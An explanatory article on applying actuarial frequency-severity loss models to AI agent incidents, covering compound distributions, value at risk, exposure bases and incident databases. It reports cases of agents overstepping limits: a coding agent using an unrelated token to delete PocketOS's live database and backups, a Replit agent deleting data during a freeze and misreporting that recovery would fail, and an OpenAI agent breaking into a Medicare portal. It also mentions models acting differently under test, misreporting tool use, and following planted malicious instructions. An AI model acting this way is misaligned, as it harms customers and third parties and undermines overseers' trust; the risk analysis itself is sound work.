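# Frequency-severity loss models applied to AI agent incidents

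## How insurers and banks turn incident records into an expected loss

A frequency-severity model estimates how many harmful events will happen in a period and how much each one will cost, then combines the two into a probability distribution for the total loss. Insurers use such models to price cover and to decide how much money to hold for a bad year, and banks have used them for losses from fraud, errors and system failures. Insurers and researchers are now trying to extend the method to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. An agent incident is an event in which an agent's own action or failure causes a loss, with or without an attacker.

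The method needs records of events and their costs. Public records describe AI agent incidents fairly well but document their costs poorly, even in the best-known cases.

### Three incidents and what they cost

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live production database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, which ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's tokens gave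 access to the whole service, including deletions. The agent deleted the volume with a single call that took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so the call deleted them too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore at the time was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, expected the billing clean-up to take weeks, and contacted lawyers. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, puts the outage at 30 hours. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, Railway later helped recover data. Crane gave no total in dollars, and the only dollar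 figure in the post, $57,000, is from a different deletion that Crane cites as a precedent. Much of the harm fell on the rental firms, whose extra hours would not show up in PocketOS's accounts.

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to block any change to live systems. The agent reported that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin tried anyway and got it back. Replit's chief executive then announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Fortune's account gives no loss figure, and the direct loss may have been little more than a few days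 of Lemkin's time. The same deletion would have cost far more if the data had been unrecoverable.

The Medicare breach of June 2026 began when OpenAI staff asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached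 patient records. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that the government had also found no sign of access to personal information when it announced the breach, though it was still investigating. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

That handling was slow. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach and another 30 before it emailed a general mailbox at the agency that runs the portal. Australian security staff then had to validate the flaw, harden the system and bring in the country's signals intelligence agency. Stone asked officials what this had cost in staff time or outside help, and they could not say. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare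 hack probe* (2026) puts OpenAI's own spending at more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month, and Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, gives the same daily figure. But that money pays for a search through 50 petabytes of records of agent activity in general, which had already led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations, so the figure does not give the cost of the Medicare breach.

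A modeller who enters these cases in a spreadsheet therefore gains three events and not one usable cost.

### The compound model

Write N for the number of incidents in a year and X for the cost of a single incident. N is the frequency, with average rate λ, and X is the severity. The aggregate loss S is the year's total:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

The total loss for a year, S, is the sum of the losses from N incidents, where both N and the size of each loss, X, are random. S is zero in a year without incidents. Actuaries call this a compound model. In its standard form, every X is an independent draw from one severity distribution, and N is independent of the X's.

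The usual first choice for N is the Poisson distribution, P(N = n) = e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!. It suits a large number of independent tasks that each have the same tiny chance of going wrong. Its variance equals its mean, so an operator averaging 100 incidents a year would see a standard deviation of 10 and would normally record between 80 and 120. Real counts often vary more than that. If the underlying rate differs from year to year, following a gamma distribution, N has a negative binomial distribution with variance λ + λ²/r, where a smaller r means the rate varies more.

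To get the mean of S, fix the number of incidents first. A year with exactly n incidents has an expected cost of nE[X]. Averaging over all values of n gives

E[S] = E[N] E[X] = λE[X]

The variance has two sources. Given n incidents, the total still varies because the individual costs do, and since independent costs add their variances, this part is nVar(X). The expected total nE[X] also moves as n moves. Adding the two sources gives

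Var(S) = E[N] Var(X) + Var(N) E[X]²

With Poisson counts Var(N) = λ, and the right-hand side becomes λ(Var(X) + E[X]²), which is

Var(S) = λE[X²]

Because the variance depends on the square of each loss, large losses weigh heavily in it. A hundred incidents of $30,000 and ten incidents of $300,000 have the same expected total, but the variance is ten times greater with the ten large ones. A modeller who records OpenAI's intrusions at many organisations as one incident instead of a hundred therefore changes the variance but not the expected loss.

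### An invented fleet

Suppose a company runs a fleet of agents that carries out 10 million tasks a year. The task count is the exposure, meaning the amount of activity that could produce a loss. Over the past year the company recorded 100 incidents that each cost more than $10,000, which is one costly mishap per 100,000 tasks. Together they cost $3 million, an average of $30,000. If next year looks the same, then λ = 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100, and

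E[S] = 100 × $30,000 = $3 million

or 30 cents a task. Dividing by exposure lets the company rescale. If it plans 15 million tasks, λ rises to 150 and the expected loss to $4.5 million, provided that the extra tasks resemble the old ones.

The expected annual loss of $3 million is a poor guide to how bad a year could get, as two versions of the fleet show. In the "even" version, each incident costs $10,000 plus an exponentially distributed random amount that averages $20,000, so very large costs are extremely unlikely. In the "lumpy" version, 999 incidents in every 1,000 cost $20,000 and the remaining one costs $10.02 million. Both versions have an average severity of $30,000, and therefore the same expected annual loss. But the lumpy fleet loses roughly $2 million in an ordinary year and roughly $12 million about once in ten years, when one of the $10.02 million incidents occurs.

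An insurer that charged the lumpy fleet exactly $3 million a year would break even over a century and might go bankrupt in its first year. It needs to know how much money would see it through a bad year, and for that insurers and banks mostly use two measures. Value at risk (VaR) at level p is the smallest amount x for which P(S ≤ x) is at least p. At the 99.9% level, the year's loss goes above the value at risk about once in 1,000 years. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average loss in the years worse than that:

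ES_p = E[S | S > VaR_p]

(The formula holds when S has a continuous distribution. Otherwise the definition averages VaR over all levels above p.) Both measures use the whole distribution of S, and the two fleets come out very differently:

| | Even fleet | Lumpy fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Standard deviation | $0.36m | $3.2m |
| VaR, 90% | $3.5m | $2.5m |
| VaR, 99% | $3.9m | $12.3m |
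| VaR, 99.9% | $4.2m | $22.2m |
| Expected shortfall, 99.9% | $4.3m | $23.9m |

At the 90% level, the lumpy fleet looks like the safer of the two, and its value at risk is even below its own mean. This is because the chance of a huge loss in a given year is about 9.5%, and value at risk at this level ignores how large losses are in the worst 10% of years. Expected shortfall at the same level is about $12 million because it averages over those years, which is the main argument for using it. Its practical drawback is that it depends on losses that hardly anyone has observed, so it is harder to estimate and to check afterwards.

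Regulators have written both measures into law. The European Union's Solvency II rules require insurers to hold capital for a 99.5% value at risk over one year, while Switzerland's solvency test uses expected shortfall at 99%. The measures are also used in pricing. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a premium for agent insurance equal to the expected claim plus a margin, plus a charge proportional to the expected shortfall at the 95% level. Under this formula, the lumpy fleet's premium would be much higher than the even fleet's for the same average loss.

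### Simulating the year

The formulas for the mean and variance do not give the full distribution of S, and only special cases have a neat one. Modellers usually simulate it. For the even fleet, a program would:

1. draw a number of incidents N from a Poisson distribution with mean 100;
2. draw N separate costs from the severity distribution;
3. add them up and store the total as one simulated year;
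4. repeat this a million times and sort the totals.

The average of the stored totals should be close to $3 million, which is a useful check on the code. The total in position 999,000 estimates the 99.9% value at risk, and the average of the 1,000 totals above it estimates the expected shortfall. With only 10,000 simulated years, just ten totals would lie above the value at risk, and the estimates would vary widely from run to run. Simulating more years reduces this noise but does not correct errors in λ or in the severity distribution.

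There is also an exact route. If the modeller rounds costs to whole units, say thousands of dollars, and f(j) is the probability that an incident costs j units, then for Poisson counts

P(S = s) = (λ/s) × Σ j f(j) P(S = s − j), summing over j from 1 to s

with P(S = 0) = e^(−λ) when no incident costs zero. Each probability follows from the ones before it. Actuaries call this Panjer's recursion, after Harry Panjer, who published it in 1981. Simulation remains more popular because it copes easily with complications such as the terms of an insurance policy.

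Policy terms can change the result a lot. An insurer rarely pays the whole of X. With a deductible D and a limit C, it pays min(max(X − D, 0), C), and the program applies that rule to each simulated cost before adding them up. If both fleets have a deductible of $25,000 and a limit of $1 million per incident, the insurer of the even fleet expects to pay about $945,000 a year, on around 47 claims. The insurer of the lumpy fleet expects to pay $100,000 a year, and the operator keeps the other $2.9 million of expected loss. That insurer pays nothing in almost every year and occasionally pays the full $1 million. Xu and colleagues use the same payment rule and multiply it by the probability of a claim, the share of the loss that the customer does not retain, and a factor for how clearly the evidence ties the loss to the agent.

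Some losses may never become claims. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that cyber policies generally assume an intruder, so a case like PocketOS, where a company's own agent deleted data using valid credentials, might not trigger the cover. An insurer's and a company's records of X can therefore include quite different losses.

### Where the model came from

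The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg set out the core of the theory in his 1903 doctoral thesis, and the mathematician Harald Cramér made it rigorous from the 1930s on. They considered an insurer that starts with some capital, collects premiums steadily and pays claims that arrive at random times in random amounts. They wanted the probability of ruin, which is the probability that the insurer ever runs out of money. The total claims up to any given time are the compound sum S.

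Banks took up the model a century later. Basel II, the international banking rules of 2004, allowed large banks to calculate how much capital to hold for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, human error, failed systems and outside events. Many used the loss distribution approach. They sorted past losses into cells by type of business and type of event, fitted a frequency and a severity distribution in each cell, simulated the annual total and took the 99.9% value at risk from the results. The Basel Committee later withdrew permission for banks to use their own models for this.

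From the late 1980s, catastrophe modellers simulated storms and earthquakes, ran them across a map of insured buildings and computed the damage, because a few decades of claims contain too few great disasters to fit a curve to. Cyber insurers have borrowed from both claims-based and simulation-based modelling. Their market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). AI agents are the newest application and the one with the least data. Xu and colleagues say that no closed claim histories for agents exist yet, so they test their method on simulated customers, public logs of coding agents and a database of 10,037 security incidents of other kinds.

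### What the model assumes

Using last year's 100 incidents to estimate next year's λ assumes a stable rate, but agent incidents tend to change it. Replit separated its test and live databases after the Lemkin deletion, and Railway patched its safeguards after PocketOS, so both companies made a repeat less likely. New models and wider permissions can raise the rate. Wider permissions can also undermine the assumption that N is independent of X, since an agent with access to more systems has more chances to do damage and can do more damage each time.

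Events must also be independent, but agents running on the same AI model may all fail for the same reason. Letting the incident rate λ vary gives some idea of the effect. If λ for the even fleet varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 30, the negative binomial formula raises the standard deviation of the annual loss from $0.36 million to $0.97 million, without changing the mean or the cost of any single incident. Infosecurity Magazine cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who thought the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

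The records must also be representative. A list of agent incidents compiled on 1 August 2026 would have missed the Medicare breach, which was then six weeks old and still unknown to OpenAI. Recorded events may also be hard to interpret. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, attributes the difficulty of pricing agents to thin audit trails and non-deterministic behaviour, which make it hard to establish what an agent did or count on it to do the same again. Averages also hide differences between customers. In the simulated portfolio of Xu and colleagues, a flat price per product overcharged low-exposure customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged financial users by as much as $55,000. The amounts depend on assumed severities, but the direction is plausible because the same deletion costs more at a bank than in a test environment.

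An estimate based on a complete and accurate record can still be wrong if the record covers too short a period. The lumpy fleet has no huge loss in nine years out of ten. In one of those years, its operator would see about 100 incidents at $20,000 each and estimate an annual loss of $2 million, which is a third too low.

Finally, E[X] has to be finite. If the chance of an extreme loss falls too slowly as the loss grows (a tail index of 1 or less), the mean is infinite. Any actual list of losses still has a finite average, so an operator could compute $30,000 from such a list and multiply it by 100 as before. But the average would tend to climb as the list grew longer, and the $3 million would not be a valid estimate of the expected loss, which is infinite.

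## Counting agent incidents and choosing what to count them against

The invented fleet's rate of one costly incident per 100,000 tasks depends on what its operator counts as an incident and what the operator divides that count by. Different choices can turn a falling rate into a rising one.

### What counts as one incident

Anyone who catalogues agent incidents needs rules for telling one event from several. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) set out detailed rules in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They give a malware campaign one record, however many victims it has. They searched 17 kinds of source for events disclosed between 2022 and 2026 and found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates.

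An insurer may need a different rule, because every victim with a policy can file a claim. Suppose one faulty update causes 100 losses of $30,000 at a customer whose policy has a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per incident. If the losses count as 100 incidents, the insurer pays $5,000 on each, or $500,000. If they count as one, it pays the full $1 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) advises insurers to consider specifying in the contract which shared causes turn several losses into one event.

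A loss model should count only realised losses in the frequency λ, but near-misses are worth recording separately because they may help to predict later accidents. Kumar and colleagues separate realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. The Replit deletion counts as realised harm. A June 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data counts as demonstrated capability, because nobody documented harm to a customer. Only 81 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted involve realised harm, so counting all 336 would make the frequency about four times as high. That share is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are, because it depends on who publishes. In the full catalogue, harm occurred in 179 of 202 records of real attacks and attacker-free failures, but in only 5 of 285 vulnerability disclosures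 and research demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells agent-security products.

The fleet's operator counts only incidents above $10,000. Public databases rarely have dollar figures, so their users have to rely on someone's judgement of severity. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pilot was tiny, but it suggests that a count of "serious" incidents could vary a good deal depending on who rates them.

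The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, but many had happened earlier. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that a cluster from Kosovo came from a deliberate search of local news there, and warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. A modeller who counted incidents by entry date would see a rise in Kosovo that was partly due to this search.

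### What to divide by

A system that does more work has more chances to fail. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars, whose crash count can serve as a risk estimate only after someone defines the driving that could have produced the crashes. Agents have no obvious equivalent of the miles a car drives. An operator could count incidents per task, action, hour, token (a chunk of text the model reads or writes) or dollar spent on the model.

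Suppose the fleet's tasks increase next year from 10 million to 15 million, and its incidents from 100 to 150. The agents also work on longer problems, so they use three times as many tokens, while the price per token falls by 60%.

| Exposure base | This year | Next year | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 15 million | Unchanged at 10 per million |
| Tokens | 200 billion | 600 billion | Halves, from 0.5 to 0.25 per billion |
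| Model spending | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | Rises from 100 to 125 per $1 million |

All three rates are correct. For forecasting, the best base is the one that incidents grow in proportion to. With records from enough periods or customers, a modeller can test this by fitting

log λ = a + b log(exposure)

and checking whether b is close to 1. The choice has consequences for pricing. Trout and colleagues consider company size and revenue, the usual proxies, too crude for agents and would prefer a direct reading of usage, such as the number of calls to the model or tokens processed. An insurer that charged this fleet per token would triple its premium for a 50% rise in incidents.

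Actions are an attractive base because they do the damage, but most can do very little. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (requests by an agent to run code, send a message and so on) made through Anthropic's public interface. Anthropic's model Claude classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible. If the invented fleet makes 20 calls per task and the same share are irreversible, it makes 200 million calls a year, of which 1.6 million are irreversible. Its 100 incidents are then one per 2 million calls, or one per 16,000 irreversible calls. Irreversible calls would probably be the better predictor, because letting agents email customers directly would immediately increase their number while barely changing the total.

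A model provider may be unable to supply the number of tasks. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably group its customers' separate requests into sessions, so it can count calls but not tasks. Its sample also over-represents work that needs many calls, such as software engineering.

### An index of incidents against usage

Trout and colleagues wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. No public dataset provides one, so the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, built an index of incidents and an index of usage for 2023 to 2025 and compared their growth. The incident index averages four series:

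- events in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI;
- OpenAI's disclosures, which combine notices and moderation measures under the EU's Digital Services Act with content reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children;
- Anthropic's disclosures, which combine banned accounts with content reported to the same centre;
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI, of which the company counted 173 in the three years.

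The usage index averages five series: monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens served across providers, and businesses' spending on access to AI models. Spending counts twice, to offset the weight of the consumer measures.

The company divided each series by its 2023 value before averaging. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, growing about 100% and 350% a year. The ratio of incidents to usage therefore fell to 19.6% of its 2023 level.

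To check whether any single source drove the result, the company recalculated the ratio with each series removed in turn. The 2025 value ranged from 11.2% without ChatGPT users to 30.9% without the AI Incident Database. The company then removed every possible pair of series, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. It rose only when both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits were removed, which left only the two AI companies' disclosures in the incident index. Trout and colleagues attribute the rise partly to missing 2023 data. The 44 declines are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the versions share most of their data and removing a series doesn't correct a bias that several share.

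How fast incident rates appear to fall depends heavily on which series are compared. Public incidents per dollar of business spending fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level in two years, or by about 70% a year, because incidents roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold. OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message, the only comparison in which both figures come from one company, fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025.

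Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three annual figures are too few to establish a trend statistically. They suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become less newsworthy, which would lower the ratio without any gain in safety. A company that invests in detection finds more violations, and its figures include harm it prevented. Reasoning models and Google's use of AI in every search inflate the token counts used to measure usage. They call the result "directional but not definitive" and add that it covers neither the absolute level of risk nor the distribution of losses.

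A more basic problem for agent insurance is that most of the index measures how people misuse chatbots and how companies moderate content. These measures count events such as banned accounts and reports of abusive material, rather than accidents such as an agent deleting a database. Even in the AI Incident Database, Atherton placed only 11 of the 148 new entries in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The ratio could therefore fall by 80% while the rate of costly agent incidents per task went up. It supports charging for usage as well as company size, as Trout and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't provide a value for λ.

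### What mandatory reporting adds

A count of reported incidents is roughly the product of three quantities:

reported incidents ≈ rate per unit of exposure × exposure × share of incidents reported

An incident count can rise because more incidents occur or because more of them are detected. Epidemiologists face the same problem when an outbreak and a testing campaign begin together, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from it in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They propose that experts place each type of AI incident in one of six phases, from no recorded occurrence through rapid expansion to rare and mitigated, using incident statistics as only one input.

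Researchers tested the statistics using self-driving cars in California, where companies must report every collision within ten days and their total miles every year. They compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which depends largely on the press. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123. Allowing for late reporting raised it to 0.199 at best, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers assigned a phase to each month from each series separately, the two agreed 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% expected by chance.

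Part of this mismatch would exist even if the press picked collisions at random, because the database includes a few incidents outside California and some with supervised Teslas, and its series has too many empty months to track another closely. Even so, a modeller with only the press-based series would have learned almost nothing about when collisions rose or fell.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the raw incident count was flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that more driving, rather than worse driving, explains the number of incidents. However, the evidence for the decline is weak. Its p-value was 0.274, so a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant.

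There is no official measure of deepfake use to divide incidents by, so the researchers used the popularity of the main open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting for this and for media attention, they found that risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before raw incident counts surged. Agents are more like deepfakes than cars here, because no public body collects data on agent incidents and agent tasks on the same basis, although operators and model providers hold usage data.

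### How much a small count can tell

Even a perfect count is partly luck. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution and a company observes n of them, the exact 95% interval for the expected number runs from

½ χ²(0.025; 2n) to ½ χ²(0.975; 2n + 2)

where χ²(p; k) is the p-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. For the fleet's 100 incidents the interval is 81 to 122, or 8.1 to 12.2 per million tasks. For 3 incidents it is 0.6 to 8.8, so the top is 14 times the bottom. Trends are harder still to establish. If the fleet's incidents fell from 100 to 85 on the same number of tasks, the p-value would be about 0.27, much like that of the Californian cars.

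A run of tasks with no incidents still gives an upper bound on the incident rate. If each of n independent tasks has probability p of causing an incident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This drops to 5% when np = 3, so after n tasks without an incident, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n (the "rule of three").

The fleet's 100 incidents cost $3 million in total, so none of them cost $10 million. After 10 million tasks without a $10 million incident, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the chance of one is below 3 in 10 million per task. At the current volume, that limit works out to three incidents a year, which would cost $30 million, ten times the expected annual loss the operator calculated from its records. To show with the same confidence that such incidents happen less than once a century, the operator would need 3 billion tasks without one, which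 would take 300 years at the current volume.

Both calculations assume that tasks fail independently and at a constant rate. The operator can check this by looking at the months. Suppose the 100 incidents fell as follows, from January to December: 4, 6, 5, 7, 3, 6, 28, 5, 9, 6, 17, 4. The mean m is 8.3 and the sample variance 51.7. In Poisson counts the two would be about equal, so these counts are overdispersed by a factor of about 6. A negative binomial distribution fits much better, with

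r = m² / (variance − m) = 8.3² / (51.7 − 8.3) ≈ 1.6

If the months are independent, the standard deviation of the annual count is 25 instead of 10, and the rough 95% interval widens from 80–120 to 51–149. July is worth checking before anyone fits a curve, because if one bad update caused most of its 28 incidents, the operator may prefer to count those as a single event with a large cost.

Overdispersion also weakens the rule of three. Under a negative binomial distribution with annual mean m and dispersion parameter r, the chance of a year without incidents is (1 + m/r)^(−r). If the rate of very large incidents varies so much between years that r = 1, a year without one is compatible with an average of up to 19 a year, rather than 3.

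### Using test results in place of field records

A new agent has no track record in deployment, but its developer can run it on thousands of test tasks and count failures. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use these results in place of claims data until they have enough claims. Tests have the advantage of measuring the current version of a particular system, whereas claims describe older versions of many systems.

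Rare failures take many runs to measure this way. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that a failure affecting one input in 10,000 may take many thousands of runs to appear even once. The fleet's costly incidents are ten times rarer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by giving each query a continuous risk score, which carries more information than a pass or a fail, and extrapolating how the scores grow with the number of queries.

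The best evidence on how well tests predict real frequencies comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed the last answer from real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write a new one. They used an automated grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then applied the same grader to real conversations after the release and compared the rates. Across 60 comparisons, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The model passed off calculations in its browser tool as web searches 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations, compared with a forecast of 1.7.

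That result is good for behaviour that ranges from common to very rare, but imprecise for pricing. An error of a factor of five either way would put the fleet's λ between 20 and 500, whereas its own records give 81 to 122 under the Poisson assumption. Overall, the forecasts also did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They did better mainly where behaviour had changed, and were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose true rate moved by at least half.

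Testing on real conversations gave OpenAI a major advantage, because most tests use invented tasks, which models can often recognise as tests. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will fail less often in that test than in use.

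The mix of hazards also differs between testing and deployment. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), one version of the Qwen3.5 model followed planted malicious instructions in 10% of all runs, but in 22% of the runs where it encountered them. An insurer needs to multiply the second figure by how often such instructions appear in the customer's work, which no test can measure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a way to limit the chance of encountering a kind of failure that testing never revealed, but it too assumes that deployment tasks come from a fixed, known distribution.

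Finally, a failure in a test is not yet a loss. In practice a person may stop the agent, or the company may restore the data, as Lemkin did. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so review may be thinnest where agents are most likely to go wrong. For the fleet, the steps from failure to costly incident might look like this:

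λ = tasks × failure rate × share not caught × share not recovered × share above $10,000

If an agent fails 1% of the time in tests that match the real work, it will fail 100,000 times in 10 million tasks. If reviewers catch 90% of those failures, backups and corrections undo 90% of the rest, and one in ten of the remaining failures costs more than $10,000, that leaves the 100 incidents observed. If reviewers become busier and catch only 80%, the number of incidents doubles to 200, even though the test results haven't changed.

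## Putting a money value on an agent incident

The operator of the invented fleet counts an incident only if it cost more than $10,000. Whether a deleted database counts depends on whose costs the operator includes and whether "cost" means the damage itself, the compensation owed or the amount an insurer pays.

### Four values for one deletion

Suppose a small company sells booking software to 50 car rental firms, and its coding agent deletes the live database. The company spends $100,000 on staff, contractors and data recovery. Each rental firm loses $5,000 through overtime and idle cars, for a total of $250,000. The economic loss, meaning the cost to everyone affected, is $350,000. If each rental firm kept a list of incidents that cost it more than $10,000, none of the 50 lists would include this one.

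Legal liability is what the software company owes to others. Suppose its contracts cap compensation at three months' fees, or $1,500 per customer. If all 50 rental firms claim, the company owes $75,000, excluding lawyers' fees. The $350,000 economic loss already includes this amount as part of the firms' losses, and the payment only moves it from the firms to the software company. Adding liability to economic loss would therefore count the $75,000 twice.

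The insured loss is what the insurer pays. With the $25,000 deductible and $1 million limit used earlier, a policy that covers both the company's own costs and its liability pays $175,000 − $25,000 = $150,000. A policy that covers only liability pays $50,000, and one that covers only incidents involving an intruder pays nothing.

Some of the harm has no market price. For example, a family stranded at a rental counter might miss a funeral. A modeller can assign a dollar figure to that, but the figure is a judgement that can't be checked against an invoice.

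Now suppose the agent runs the same command on a test copy, which a script can rebuild in ten minutes:

| | Live database | Test copy |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | $350,000 | Close to zero |
| Legal liability | $75,000 | $0 |
| Insured loss, broadest policy | $150,000 | $0 |
| Harm with no market price | Stranded travellers | None |

The PocketOS agent deleted a live database while doing a job in a test environment, so an insurer needs to know more than where an agent is supposed to work.

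A frequency-severity model can use any of the dollar figures, as long as it uses the same measure throughout. An insurer setting premiums needs the insured loss. An operator deciding how much to set aside needs its own costs plus its liability, $175,000 here, minus whatever its insurance will reliably pay.

That last amount is often uncertain. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report for which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND read policy wordings that US insurers had filed with regulators. Some insurers exclude AI losses and some expressly cover them, but the largest group does neither. Romanosky and Robinson inferred that group by elimination and expect its silence to cause disputes. The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are less worried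 because they think existing liability policies cover AI liability without mentioning it. Even if they are right, liability cover would not pay for the $100,000 the software company spent on recovery.

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) reports that Air Canada owed a passenger US$482 plus legal costs after its chatbot misinformed him about a refund. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. That case concerned pirated books in training data, so it doesn't indicate what an agent incident would cost, but it shows that liability can exceed insurance coverage.

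### Why public records rarely hold a dollar cost

The missing cost figures for PocketOS and the Medicare breach are to be expected. Reporters write about an incident within days, but the bills arrive over months. Companies rarely record the staff time spent on an incident as a separate expense, and a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason not to publish an estimate of the damage.

Insurers know what claims cost, but they record many AI losses under other categories. Allianz Commercial reported in November 2026 that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk, yet AI is not among the top 20 causes of loss in claims data. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports Allianz's explanation that many AI losses end up under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' cover, and that most insurers have no system for tracking AI's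 part in a claim. Employees also use AI tools without approval, so the policyholder may not know that AI was involved. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, reports that another insurer, AXA XL, named four ways AI could cause a loss, from a deepfake payment fraud to an outage at an AI provider, and that each involves different policies.

Allianz calls the confirmed losses the tip of the iceberg. This is plausible but hard to check, and Allianz sells insurance against such losses. The examples in its press release, reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), are accidents blamed on vehicle safety systems and shareholder suits over misleading statements about AI. Allianz thinks these cases could cost the industry around $100 million, but neither type resembles an agent incident such as the deletion of a database.

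### What 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits cover

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Romanosky and Robinson published on 16 September 2026, covers 713 incidents from the AI Incident Database and 249 lawsuits from the Database of AI Litigation, all involving generative AI. Sellers, in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (October 2026), wrote that organisations that deploy AI "barely register" in the study.

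In Hinton's counts, misinformation and deepfakes account for 599 of the incidents, or 84%, so most of the victims are people whom someone impersonated or deceived. Plaintiffs in 150 of the lawsuits, or 60%, accuse AI developers of violating intellectual property rights or training their models improperly. A deleted database would be among the other 114 incidents, and a lawsuit about one would be among the other 99 lawsuits. Those numbers are upper limits on the cases involving agents, because both groups include many other things.

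They are also counts of cases, and say nothing about cost. A $1.5 billion settlement and a $482 refund would each count once.

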